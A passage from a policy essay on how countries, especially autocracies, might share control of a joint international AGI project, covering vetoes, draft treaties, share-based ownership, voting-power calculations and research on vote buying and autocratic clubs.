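The two governments' vetoes under the treaty protect a ban, though, and would work differently in a project that had an AGI to run. When the governments disagree, the ban usually stays as it is, which is what its supporters want. A veto could do harm even under the treaty, because if the head of the technical body tightened the limits in an emergency, the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

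A veto on the board of an AGI project could stop a new training run, but it could also block an order to shut down a faulty model. Members who distrust each other would need a rule that lets any one of them stop an activity and requires all of them to agree before it restarts. This would give China a strong defence against American domination without letting it direct the AGI. It would also let either China or the United States halt the project over a dispute unrelated to AI.

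Rivals can also make deals. Washington and Beijing might agree not to interfere with what the other does at home and in its own region, and such a deal would be more dangerous for the rest of the world than continued suspicion between them.

### Who speaks for humanity

The argument from legitimacy would bring in far more countries. AGI would change life everywhere, so people everywhere should have a say in it. In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity must be shaped by all humanity*, UN Secretary-General Guterres (2026) said in Shanghai in July that "Every nation needs a seat at the table." He added that neither a handful of countries nor a handful of companies could govern AI. In Geneva earlier that month, he had described AI's spread as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent".

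The table he meant was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every country. He was not talking about a joint AGI project, and a seat in a dialogue gives no one control over a model. But the gap he described is real. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most important international work on AI.

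According to the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or "social system". The initiative opposes drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive groups that hold other countries back. It calls for decisions by consensus and supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) told a UN meeting that every country was entitled to contribute to decisions and benefit from the results "on an equal footing". In July, Xi (2026) repeated the call for consensus in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

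One argument for including autocracies is that a government qualifies for membership by governing a sovereign state. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of the body that 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July, finds that China's documents base membership on sovereignty and not on shared values. This benefits China, which would fail any test of free elections, but most international bodies also admit undemocratic states.

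China's statements are about AI in general, and none proposes shared control of an AGI or offers other countries a vote on what Chinese laboratories build. They are also hard to reconcile with the inclusive proposals. MAGIC would bar every government from developing advanced AI outside the project, whereas China says all governments have an equal right to develop AI. And if an AGI project made every decision by consensus, any member could block a fix to a faulty model specification.

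Whether giving an unelected government a seat adds legitimacy depends partly on the founders' aims. If they want countries to obey the project's rules, the government is the right party to include, because it controls the police and the data centres. Supporters of a democratic coalition are right that the seat does much less to give people a say in their own future.

Giving an authoritarian state a share of control may give its people some representation, because they share some interests with their rulers. Neither group wants to be conquered by a foreign power or killed by an AI. A Chinese delegate might represent China's people fairly well on those subjects, but would represent the police if the board were deciding whether the project's models should help them find dissidents.

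Leaving the government out doesn't give its people a voice either, since delegates elected by somebody else would then decide for them. Hausenloy and colleagues reply similarly that inclusive membership would improve on the present, when a few companies decide behind closed doors. They don't distinguish between elected and unelected governments. The comparison with companies is fair, but it would also favour a coalition of democracies. A poor representative is probably better than none when the board is dealing with shared dangers, but may be worse when it is deciding how members can use AI on their own people.

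If every country joined with one vote, autocracies would have about 51% of the votes by V-Dem's count. Weighting the votes by population would raise their share to about three-quarters. Ghassim and Pauli's survey gives some reason to doubt that the public would consider equal votes for countries legitimate. Founders who wanted to include every country but keep democracies in the majority would have to weight the votes by something else. The obvious candidate is money, as in MacAskill's draft, but that would favour the rich countries whose dominance China objects to.

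## Partial membership, and plans without a single project

The founders of a joint AGI project could offer a country less than a vote, either by rewarding it for staying out of the race or by letting it join only the less sensitive work. Some writers would instead drop the single project, and either sell foreigners shares in AGI companies or let companies in many countries advance together. An autocracy would gain something under each of these plans, but some gains would be much easier to take back than others.

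### Rewards for keeping the rules

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought has a detailed scheme of rewards without votes. A country outside the project is in good standing if it meets two conditions:

- It has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ floating-point operations without the project's permission.
- It has not carried out cyberattacks or other aggressive acts against member countries.

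In return, a country in good standing receives part of the profits. It can buy access to whichever models the project decides to release, and trade in new products that AI has developed. The members promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, and to give it a fair share of any resources that AI makes valuable. A country that isn't in good standing gets none of this, and the members exclude it from all AI-related trade. That penalty would grow over time, and would be close to a general embargo once AI designed or made most goods.

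Neither condition concerns how a government treats its own people. A dictatorship could use AI to track down dissidents and still qualify, as long as it trained no very large models and left the members alone. MacAskill includes a promise not to use AI to persecute people at home, but lists it among the things these countries receive, so it seems to bind the members. Invading a country outside the project wouldn't break the conditions either.

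Countries in good standing would get a modest share of the profits. MacAskill reserves 10% of the equity for them, half split equally between countries and half by population. If every UN member qualified, an autocracy of 50 million people would get about 0.056% of the profits. On profits of $1 trillion, that is $560 million, or $11 a person. China would get about 0.9%, although it has roughly 17% of the world's people. It is the outsider most able to build AGI by itself, so it would probably accept such a small share only if it expected to lose the race anyway. It could get more by joining and buying shares.

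Deciding whether a country is in good standing takes two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill doesn't specify whether countries start out in good standing. If they do, six of the nine founders would have to agree before a country lost its benefits. If each country has to apply, the United States could block any application, because no proposal can reach two-thirds of the votes without its 52%.

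The project can also change the limit on training runs as algorithms improve. MacAskill doesn't list this among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently lower the limit by itself, and countries outside the project would have to comply or lose their benefits.

### Membership in tiers

A project could also admit many countries but give most of them a smaller role. Under the MAGIC proposal, many countries would enforce the ban but few would do the research. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a more formal system of tiers. The blueprint, written for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes a European institution that would build trustworthy general-purpose AI and cost €30–35 billion in its first three years.

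Full members would vote and have access to the models that need the most security. Partial members would get products that run in the cloud, and could join foundational research that isn't sensitive. Both would pay, but full members would pay substantially more. Both would also have to meet entry criteria, which might include democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and the standards would be stricter for full members. Companies with worrying ties to untrusted governments could lose access even if based in a full member's territory, which would make it harder for an autocracy to gain access through a friendly firm.

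These tiers separate countries by how much the others trust them with secrets. Only full members vote, and the board of member representatives makes the final decision on the safety and security framework, so partial members have no say in the rules. Founders who wanted China's help in writing safety rules, but not in frontier research, would need to hold separate votes on the two subjects.

Safety work is also hard to separate from frontier research. A scientist can't find out whether the newest model deceives its users without testing that model. Researchers from a partial member could study weaker models, and some of what they learned would apply to the strongest ones, but they would have to rely on the other members' reports of how the strongest ones behave.

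Petropoulos and colleagues also want a plan with preset triggers, so that as AI becomes more capable the institution could require more vetting and security clearances, or centralise its work. This is sensible, but it would probably reduce the work open to partial members as the project got closer to AGI.

The founders would be the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. They would include Hungary, which V-Dem classifies as an autocracy. If the democracy criteria applied only to newcomers, an applicant about as democratic as Hungary could fail criteria that Hungary never had to meet.

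### Shares instead of seats

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that centralising AGI development in the West would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it describes this conclusion as very uncertain.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests an alternative that relies on ordinary company law. One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments all over the world could buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. He thinks the present situation is already a rough version of this, since anyone can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta.

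Bostrom would encourage rival governments to invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. He sets no democratic requirement for buying ordinary shares. But some classes of share could carry many more votes than others. In his example, Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have 10 and Class C shares have 1,000. The company could reserve Classes B and C for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

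Suppose a company had 900 million Class A shares, 90 million Class B and 10 million Class C. An autocracy that bought 20 million Class A shares would own 2% of the company and cast less than 0.2% of the votes. Even if it owned 20% of the company, the ceiling, it would cast only 1.7% of the votes. The share counts are invented, but a company with this kind of structure could sell a foreign government a large part of its profits while giving it almost no control.

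Bostrom argues that this would still be fairer than a US national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who aren't American. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. He gets about 0.96 for the US project, even if all Americans controlled it equally, and estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

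The comparison is reasonable for profits but less so for control. If an autocracy's sovereign wealth fund bought the shares, the country's rulers, not its citizens, would cast the votes. The American government would also have powers that no shareholder has, such as blocking a product or banning its sale abroad.

Bostrom admits that the US government might restrict exports, and that China might then build its own AGI even if it had invested heavily in American companies. He thinks the chance to own shares is currently far from enough to make rivals give up their own efforts, though it might make them hurry a little less. A purely national project would offer rivals nothing, so he is probably right that they would have even more reason to race against it.

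### Many companies and public research

The AI Futures Project recommends a plan that depends on a deal between governments rather than a single project. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, delaying its arrival from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this "the least bad plan we currently know of".

The central policy is "total research transparency", which requires AI companies to publish their research, including the code that trains their models, so that companies elsewhere can catch up and outsiders can look for dangers. Dozens of companies in several countries then advance slowly, while American and Chinese regulators ban the most dangerous research. But the plan bans companies from publishing their models' weights, and *total research transparency would be nice* notes that the plan also protects customers'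 data.

The other main policy is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each of the two powers makes its data centres vulnerable to the other, so either could destroy its rival's computing power if it was willing to lose its own.

This would give China more independence than any seat on a joint board. China would have its own frontier companies and regulators and a threat to use against the United States, and nobody could outvote it on what its models obey. A smaller autocracy would get the published research but would need a lot of chips to use it.

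*ai 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements between governments. In the scenario, regulators prohibit a training method if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it unsafe. The critic doubts that Beijing or Washington would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how they would resolve disputes.

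The critic also thinks the threat of destruction would work less well than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles, but to judge whether a dangerous jump in AI has begun, governments might have to rely on experts who disagree. And if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain an advantage unrelated to safety by destroying both sides' computing power.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and was open to better proposals. He or she also thought that muddling through with transparency would still improve on the present. That may be true, but it doesn't address the worry that governments would refuse to sign. A joint project has an advantage here because its founders must at least agree on how to vote.

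### One autocracy under each plan

The table uses a hypothetical autocracy with 50 million people, a rich sovereign wealth fund and some large data centres, but no company close to building AGI. It assumes that the state buys 2% wherever it can buy shares.

| Arrangement | Votes | Revenue | Model access | Weights | Obligations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good standing in MacAskill's draft | None | About 0.056% of profits | Paid access to models the project releases | None | Train nothing above the limit without permission; don't attack members |
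| Non-founding member in MacAskill's draft | 2%, with a board seat | About 2% of profits | The same, plus the right to buy frontier chips | None | Invest; accept the training limit and inspections |
| Partial member of CERN for AI | None | Possibly a share, as a contributor | Lower-security products in the cloud | None | Pay; meet the entry criteria, perhaps including democracy |
| Shareholder under Bostrom's model | Under 0.2% with the share classes above | 2% of distributed profits | Whatever the company sells and the host lets it export | None, unless it hosts a copy | Pay for the shares |
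| Participant in Plan A | None; it bargains | Whatever its own companies earn | Its own companies' models, and any it can buy abroad | Those of models its companies train | Publish research; accept monitoring and bans on dangerous methods |

The country would have hardly any control over the leading models under any of these plans, but it might still prefer some to others. A government that wanted income could do well under Bostrom's plan, under which it would have to do little more than buy shares. One that wanted its own AI industry would be better off under Plan A.

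### Promises after AGI

The founders might have little reason to keep their side of a bargain with outsiders once they had AGI. A country with no vote would then depend on their goodwill.

A similar bargain already exists on a small scale. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes agreements in which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates provide money for large AI data centres and the United States provides the technology. The Gulf monarchies get no vote on what American laboratories build. The arrangement can work because each side still has something the other wants. The United States also controls the terms of its exports, and has already issued and rescinded one major set of rules, the AI Diffusion Rule.

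MacAskill's scheme has some protection against broken promises. If countries start out in good standing, the United States would need support from other founders to remove one, and those founders might want to keep their word. A project that dominates the world economy could also easily afford to keep the promise of a tenth of its profits.

But the founders could keep to the treaty and still give outsiders much less than they expected, for example by releasing only weak models or lowering the limit on training runs. The treaty is also temporary.

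Whether a small share of a huge fortune would satisfy a government depends on what it wants. Bostrom points out that if AGI made the world rich enough, even a tiny share could meet most material needs. He doubts that this would reassure governments beforehand, and some of them care about their position relative to others. Wealth won't make a ruler who fears conquest feel safer if another country has an army he can't resist. Such a ruler would care most about the promise to respect his sovereignty, and a project with a decisive lead could break that promise without much risk.

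Any guarantee that didn't depend on the founders' goodwill, such as a shut-off switch, would itself give its holder a share of control. Benefits without control would therefore depend on that goodwill, which makes them look like a weak offer for China. But a country that could neither build AGI nor stop others from building it might reasonably accept the offer, since it would give up very little.

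### If a government seizes the company

A shareholder has to trust the government that hosts the company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US government might be able to take direct control of AGI development with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. The AI Futures Project is more confident, arguing in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that a president can already use the act to "hijack" a company whenever he likes, and can destroy its income with export controls.

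Bostrom agrees that investors could reasonably worry about this. He thinks AGI companies might be easier targets than arms manufacturers, because they would make enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame them for lost jobs. He hopes rich and powerful shareholders would defend their investments. He also suggests signing treaties to protect investors and keeping some data centres and copies of the weights abroad.

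Another of his safeguards would give each of several countries a cryptographic key. The countries would use these keys to send regular signed messages to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six would have to stop sending messages to shut the data centres down. An autocracy with one key would have part of a veto, even if it owned no shares.

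The keys would protect investors only if the US government couldn't get round them, for example by copying the weights to machines without the safeguard. Keeping copies abroad would be a stronger deterrent, because the host countries could seize them if the government broke its promises. But an autocracy that hosted a copy could also seize it for other reasons, and would then have more power than any vote in these plans would give it.

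A seizure might leave foreign shareholders no worse off than if the project had been national from the start, apart from losing the money they paid. This is a good argument for Bostrom's plan if a shareholder country couldn't have built AGI anyway, but a much weaker one if the country had slowed its own programme because it relied on its shares.

Under Plan A, openness is supposed to provide the protection. Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that states committed most of the worst abuses of the past, and that the plan would give them new tools for repression, including devices to monitor traffic in data centres. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the US government can already see what happens in those data centres, and that monitoring would let the public and foreign governments see it too. A commenter on the LessWrong critique disputes the first claim,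 arguing that the government now needs good reason to suspect wrongdoing before it can demand users' conversations, so direct access to the hardware would be a substantial escalation.

Openness would give some protection if a president seized an American company. He would gain no secret methods, because every other company would already have them, and foreign regulators would probably notice the change. But he would gain the company's weights and data centres. Other countries could resist only if they had comparable models and enough computing power to run them, so China might be able to, but the autocracy in the table probably couldn't.

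The scenario barely tests this danger. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, it has America make only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and sometimes try to thwart it. If an American president broke the deal, China's last resort would be to destroy American computing power and lose its own, and a small autocracy would have to rely on China being willing to do that.

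## Whether an autocratic member's vote disperses power

People who want an autocracy on the board hope it would vote against anyone who tried to take over the project. This would work only if its government were willing to vote no and the other members needed its vote. Under Forethought's draft treaty, an autocracy would have little power to stop the United States, but it could sometimes help the United States overrule the other founders.

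### Who instructs the delegate

A board delegate is an agent, someone who acts on behalf of others, called principals. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority, and counts as a principal only someone who can both grant that authority and take it back. By this definition, the power to impeach the American president isn't enough to make Congress his principal.

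In a democracy, voters choose a president or a legislature, the head of government appoints ministers, and the ministers appoint and instruct the delegate. In an autocracy, authority starts with the ruler, or the small group who could replace him, and can pass almost directly to the delegate.

| Point in the chain | Democracy | Autocracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing the leader | Voters can do it at an election, and in many countries the legislature can do it sooner | Senior party officials, generals or relatives might do it, at great personal risk |
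| Blocking an instruction | Courts can rule it unlawful, and the legislature can withhold money or refuse to ratify a treaty | Courts and legislatures rarely defy the ruler |
| Overruling the delegate | The minister or head of government can do it at once | The ruler can do it at once |
| Buying the vote | The buyer must satisfy a leader who needs millions of votes, or bribe officials without the press finding out | The buyer must satisfy the ruler and the few people who keep him in power |

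Hawkins and colleagues note that outsiders may bypass the principals and try to influence agents directly. A foreign government could bribe a delegate from a democracy or an autocracy, though the delegate's superiors might notice if he voted oddly. If an autocrat has sold the vote himself, an honest delegate can do little to stop him and could lose his job for trying.

Delegates can also fail the governments they represent without taking a bribe, by making little effort or by steering policy towards their own preferences. This would be easy on an AGI board, since delegates might understand the technology much better than the politicians who sent them. An autocrat may get more obedient delegates because he can punish them severely, but that obedience makes them less useful as independent judges of what the project is doing.

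Giving delegates more formal freedom might not help. Hawkins and colleagues point out that UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could decide which sites to inspect and how to gather evidence, but had little real independence because the United States and other Security Council members kept pressing them for specific results. Delegates required by treaty to act for all humanity could face the same kind of pressure.

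The democratic chain also gives less protection than the table suggests, because heads of government often run foreign policy with little supervision. A president can change a delegate's instructions in an afternoon. Voters may have to wait years to respond, courts are often reluctant to rule on foreign affairs, and perhaps only a few legislators would be cleared to know what the project was doing.

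*Buying Votes and International Organizations*, a working paper on American influence at the UN, argues that major powers reward other governments directly when voters at home approve, but hide the rewards from sceptical voters by using bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. The paper tests this with Security Council votes from 1960 to 2015, and finds that states allied with the United States receive more bilateral aid. If the argument is right, voters do restrain democratic governments, which would otherwise have no reason to hide the rewards. But those governments can also evade that restraint, and a secret AGI board would make it easier to do so.

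Elections restrain a leader only while he expects to face one he could lose. If a vote on the board could give him lasting control of an AGI, he might no longer expect that. Voters may therefore have the least control over their leader's board vote on the most important decisions.

A legislature could strengthen its check on the executive by making the country's participation in the project depend on a law that lapses every year unless legislators renew it. In the United States, the president would then answer to Congress on the project, because Congress would grant the authority to participate and could end it without the president's signature. An autocracy could pass the same law, but its legislature would probably renew it whenever the ruler asked.

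### What the votes can do

Forethought's draft divides votes in proportion to equity, meaning ownership of the project. The United States would get 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The draft reserves another 10% for countries in good standing and lets anyone else who joins buy the remaining 23%, though companies wouldn't get votes with their shares.

The United States could, by design, make ordinary decisions alone. Forethought explains in its introduction to the series that limiting other countries' influence to a few decisions should make the plan more acceptable to Washington and less bureaucratic.

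The major decisions include which laboratory builds the AGI, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and what constraints to put on the model specification. MacAskill wants these constraints to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. But the budget and senior appointments aren't on the list, so the United States could apparently decide those by itself.

The original Intelsat gave America's allies more say over money. According to Forethought's history of the consortium, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for fourteen kinds of important decision, including the budget and contracts. For some of these, the extra share fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

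A major decision in MacAskill's plan needs two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders, so the United States can always block it. The founders together have 67% of the votes, only a third of a percentage point more than required, so outsiders can't block a decision on which all nine agree.

The position is less simple when the founders disagree. Suppose the eight smaller founders have equal shares of about 1.9% each, all the equity carries votes, and an abstention counts as a vote not cast in favour. The United States would then need these votes from outsiders:

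| Founders who refuse | Votes of the United States and the founders who agree | Outside votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.0% | None |
| One | 65.1% | About 1.5% |
| Two | 63.3% | About 3.4% |
| Three | 61.4% | About 5.3% |
| Four | 59.5% | The proposal fails, because only five founders agree |

If the outsiders abstain, a single founder can stop a major decision. If an autocracy has bought the whole 23% and votes with Washington, together they have 75% and can override up to three founders. The autocracy would need only 5.3% to do this.

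On these assumptions, the autocracy's vote does more to help the United States than to restrain it. It has no effect on ordinary decisions, however the founders vote. On other decisions, any one of the nine founders can block a proposal if the autocracy abstains, but blocking takes four founders if the autocracy supports the United States. The autocracy can't block a proposal that all nine founders support.

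The Shapley-Shubik index measures each member's voting power. If members join a proposal's supporters one at a time, a member's power is the share of all possible orders in which its arrival turns a losing proposal into a winning one. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, cite a calculation by Barry O'Neill that gives each of the Council's five permanent members 19.6% of the power and each of its ten temporary members less than 0.2%.

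The next table applies the index to major decisions in MacAskill's plan, assuming that one autocracy owns the entire 23% and that countries in good standing never vote in favour. Under the full rule, the autocracy is decisive when it joins after the United States and five, six or seven of the smaller founders, which happens in 23.3% of the possible orders.

| Rule for major decisions | United States | The autocracy | Each smaller founder |
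| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds of all equity, and six founders | 34.4% | 23.3% | 5.3% |
| Two-thirds of all equity only | 51.1% | 40.0% | 1.1% |
| Two-thirds of equity without the reserved 10%, and six founders | 44.4% | 0% | 6.9% |

The second row matters because MacAskill includes the six-founder rule in his summary of the plan but not in the treaty text. Without the rule, the United States and an autocracy with 14.7% of the equity could rewrite the model specification even if all eight other founders objected. The rule is therefore the main protection against a deal between the United States and one large outside investor.

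The third row depends on whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. It may not, because the treaty text lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership but not of good standing. Two-thirds of the remaining 90% is 60%, and the United States and any five other founders have 61.4%. They would then never need the autocracy's vote, and that vote couldn't help the United States override anyone.

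Selling shares in stages raises another problem. If unsold shares don't count, the United States alone would have more than two-thirds of the votes until outsiders invested, and only the founders' rule would restrain it. A treaty should specify which total the two-thirds is measured against, because even with the founders' rule, an autocracy that owned the whole 23% could have 23.3% of the voting power or none, depending on that total.

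The index measures each member's opportunity to decide a vote, but it doesn't predict how members will vote. It treats every order of joining a coalition as equally likely, although New Zealand would usually be easier for Washington to persuade than China. Governments may also prefer to avoid close votes. Intelsat made most of its decisions unanimously, even though the United States had a majority. But members of an AGI project are most likely to need the voting rules when they can't agree.

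### The price of a vote

A president who needed only 5.3% more votes might try to buy them. *International Vote Buying* (2013), a law article, observes that states routinely offer one another material benefits for votes in international institutions. This would be bribery in a domestic election, but international law allows it, so it would probably be legal under an AGI treaty unless the treaty banned it.

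The best-known evidence comes from Kuziemko and Werker's study of the Security Council. Temporary members serve for two years and can't immediately stand again, so researchers can compare a country's aid before, during and after its term. In data on developing countries from 1946 to 2001, American aid rose by 59% when a country joined the Council. UN aid rose by 8%, mainly through UNICEF, where the United States has had great influence.

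The simplest alternative explanation is that membership brings a country's needs to the world's attention. Kuziemko and Werker tested this by counting *New York Times* articles about the Council. In the third of years with the fewest articles, members received essentially no extra American aid. In the third with the most, their aid rose by nearly 170%. Aid began to rise in the year a country was elected and returned to roughly its old level after the term ended. If membership had only drawn attention to a country's poverty, its aid would probably have stayed high.

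A typical developing country on the Council could expect an extra $16 million from the United States in an average year and $45 million in an important one. These governments had very little formal voting power. An autocracy that could supply the last 5.3% in the AGI project would have much more voting power, and could presumably ask for more in return.

Kuziemko and Werker show how much aid the United States paid, but not whether the aid changed any votes. They can't know how a country would have voted without it, and governments rarely bring a resolution to a vote unless they expect it to pass. The United States can also punish countries instead of paying them, as it did when it cut Yemen's aid after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

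Research on the UN General Assembly comes closer to measuring whether money changes votes. *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* covers 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and concludes that American aid buys support. The most effective kinds were general budget support and grants without conditions, which a government can largely spend as it likes. Aid from the other G7 countries showed no comparable pattern.

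Carter and Stone's *Sincere or Strategic?* (2010) also found that governments vote strategically when the United States links aid to votes, as American law has required since 1985. *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly* (2020) objects that a later version of their statistical method treats the exchange as if it happened only once. The same governments meet every year, so a country might vote with the United States now in the hope of a later reward.

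Selectorate theory is one reason to expect autocracies to sell concessions for less than democracies would. It holds that a leader survives by satisfying a winning coalition, the people whose support he can't do without. In a democracy this may be millions of voters, and in a dictatorship a few hundred officials and officers. If each supporter must receive $100 to accept a concession, a dictator with 300 essential supporters needs about $30,000, while an elected leader with ten million needs about $1 billion.

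Marginal Revolution's *Bribery at the UN* (2006) reports, from a talk by Werker, that democracies received more American aid on average but autocracies got bigger increases when they joined the UN Security Council. The blog's explanation is that autocrats have no voters to worry about and that the aid goes directly to the person selling the vote. The journal version of the study doesn't include this comparison, so it deserves less weight than the main results. Also, if autocracies' votes are cheap, a buyer should choose them more often but pay less each time, so their average aid could go up or down.

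Democracies may sell their votes too. They support the United States on important votes in the UN General Assembly more than other countries do, and Carter and Stone (2014) ask in *Democracy and Multilateralism* whether this is because of shared views or American pressure. To the extent that it's pressure, having an elected government doesn't make a member's vote independent.

These studies apply more to poor members than to rich ones. Kuziemko and Werker left out high-income countries and China, and neither China nor Saudi Arabia would change its vote on AGI for $45 million. But a buyer could offer other things, such as chips, access to models, or silence about human rights. An autocracy without its own AI industry might value any of these more than money.

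Selectorate theory also suggests when no offer would be enough. If a proposal would let an American president disarm China, the Chinese leadership could lose everything, and *c* would be enormous. If it would only weaken the AGI's protections for dissidents or American voters, the same leaders might lose nothing, and could support it in return for little or even nothing. An autocrat's vote is therefore a better safeguard against foreign conquest than against tyranny within another member state.

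If Washington and Beijing both sat on an AGI board, small members of every kind could probably charge more for their votes, and neither power could be sure of getting them. *Aid for Vote?* argues that when the United States is the only country buying votes, it should spend its aid on governments that would otherwise oppose it. When a rival is also bidding, as in the Cold War, the United States has to pay its supporters as well. The paper finds that the United States gave more aid to countries with unfavourable positions only after the Cold War.

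### A board with two members

Goldstein and Salib propose equal American and Chinese control, under which small members' votes wouldn't matter. If both governments had to approve every decision, an American president who wanted the AGI to obey him alone would need China's consent and couldn't win over smaller members instead. This would give China far more power to restrain him than holding 23% of the equity.

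An autocratic member's vote is a weak safeguard because only two people might have to agree to make the project autocratic. MacAskill and Hadshar's model gives the leader of a democracy a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. Adding a second democracy with a veto lowers the chance that both leaders want an autocratic project to 4%. China's leader already governs as an autocrat, so if the model counts him as certain to want one, adding China instead leaves the chance at 20%.

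That comparison is too harsh on China, because two people who each want to dominate the world can't both succeed. Let *d* be the chance that they agree to share power. The risk of a joint takeover is then 0.2 × *d*. If *d* is 20%, the risk is 4%, and China's veto would protect the project as well as a second democracy's veto does in the original model. If *d* is higher, China's veto would protect it less well.

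The value of *d* is unknown, but it should depend on whether the two leaders can divide control of the AGI. A deal is fairly easy to imagine if each can have a copy that obeys him within his own territory. It is much less likely if a single system must take orders from one person, because each leader then has good reason to fear that the other will betray him. Engineers who make the model hard to divide or copy might therefore affect the risk of collusion as much as diplomats do.

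A third government with a veto would make collusion harder, but it would also make decisions harder to reach. Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less to an international organisation when their preferences differ widely, or when its voting rules don't match the distribution of power. Rivals on a board might therefore keep important decisions away from it. An autocracy could then have a veto under the treaty while a laboratory or a national government makes those decisions.

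### The largest member

An autocracy's vote disperses power when the project can't act without its consent and the proposed action threatens its ruler. China's veto on a two-member board could meet both conditions if the US president wanted to dominate China too. A minority shareholding in MacAskill's plan usually wouldn't let an autocracy block a decision.

The largest member's political system matters more under that plan. The other founders could outvote a dictator in New Zealand, but one in the United States could make every ordinary decision and block every major one. Half of the project's computing power would also be on American territory, though the other founders would still have the shut-off switches.

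He could also block any attempt to punish him, because MacAskill counts enforcing the members' agreements as a major decision. Amending the treaty is a major decision too, so the other members couldn't vote to reduce his share, and removing a dominant member altogether would be even harder. The decline in American democracy that Nord and colleagues found is therefore more worrying for this plan than the same decline in any other founder would be.

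Founders who feared this could get more protection by capping the American vote than by excluding a small autocracy. Intelsat eventually capped the US vote at 40%. With the same cap, the United States could still block major decisions but would need a partner to pass ordinary ones. An autocracy with a little over 10% could be that partner, so the cap would work best if the founders also limited how much equity any one outsider could buy.

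Moving more decisions onto the major list would help without taking shares from Washington. The budget and senior appointments are good candidates, because a president who controlled both could fill the project with loyal staff before he needed to change the model specification.

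## Whether membership strengthens repressive governments

Membership in the project could help a ruler at home even if his delegate had little power on the board. It could give him prestige, money, technology or protection from outside criticism.

Each of these effects would leave different evidence. If prestige helps rulers, people should think better of their government after it joins an organisation, or protest against it less, even when membership brings no money. If money helps rulers, they should gain most where membership brings the most money, and that money should reach the people who keep them in power. If an organisation protects its members, foreign governments and international bodies can be expected to criticise or punish members less than non-members that treat their people just as badly.

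Comparing members with non-members isn't enough to show any of this, because governments choose which organisations to join and organisations choose whom to admit, so the two groups may have differed all along. Researchers call this a selection effect. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2009), in *Selling Out on the UN Security Council*, compare it to the higher death rate among people in hospital, which arises because hospitals take in the sick. Similarly, a ruler determined to stay in power might join organisations that promise to help him, but might have lasted just as long without them.

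### Clubs of autocrats

Many regional organisations consist mainly of autocracies. The political scientist Maria Debre calls them "dictators' clubs", and in *Five Questions on How Dictators’ Clubs are Defending Autocracy* (2025) she discusses how autocrats use them to protect their rule. Her book on the subject covers 72 organisations between 1945 and 2020 and 119 autocratic regimes, according to a CIA review (2025).

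An earlier version of her analysis covers 120 regimes and 70 organisations up to 2010. For each regime, she found the most autocratic organisation it belonged to and averaged the other members' autocracy scores. She estimated that a regime would typically survive about 40 years when the other members were unusually democratic for the sample (one standard deviation below the average score) and about 70 years when they were unusually autocratic.

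Membership protected these regimes against democratic change but had no measurable effect on the chance that another autocratic group would take over, for instance in a coup. She suggests that autocrats help one another mainly when the danger could spread to them. The Southern African Development Community supported Robert Mugabe's government during Zimbabwe's 2008 election crisis, but did not intervene in 2017 when the army removed him and a party colleague replaced him.

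This pattern makes the finding more credible. If autocratic organisations simply attracted regimes that were already stable, their members should probably have been safer from coups too. Geography could also explain the finding, since a country surrounded by dictatorships will belong to organisations full of them, but the result weakened only slightly when she allowed for the share of autocracies in each region.

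Cottiero and Haggard (2022), in *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule*, tackle selection more directly. They study 205 authoritarian governments in 103 countries from 1951 to 2010, and first estimate how likely each government was to join more authoritarian organisations. They then measure how democratic its fellow members were, on average, across all its regional organisations. When those fellow members were one standard deviation more authoritarian, the government's own score on a ten-point democracy scale later fell by these amounts:

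| Time elapsed | Fall in democracy score |
| --- | --- |
| One year | 0.07 points (weak evidence) |
| Three years | 0.18 points |
| Five years | 0.31 points |

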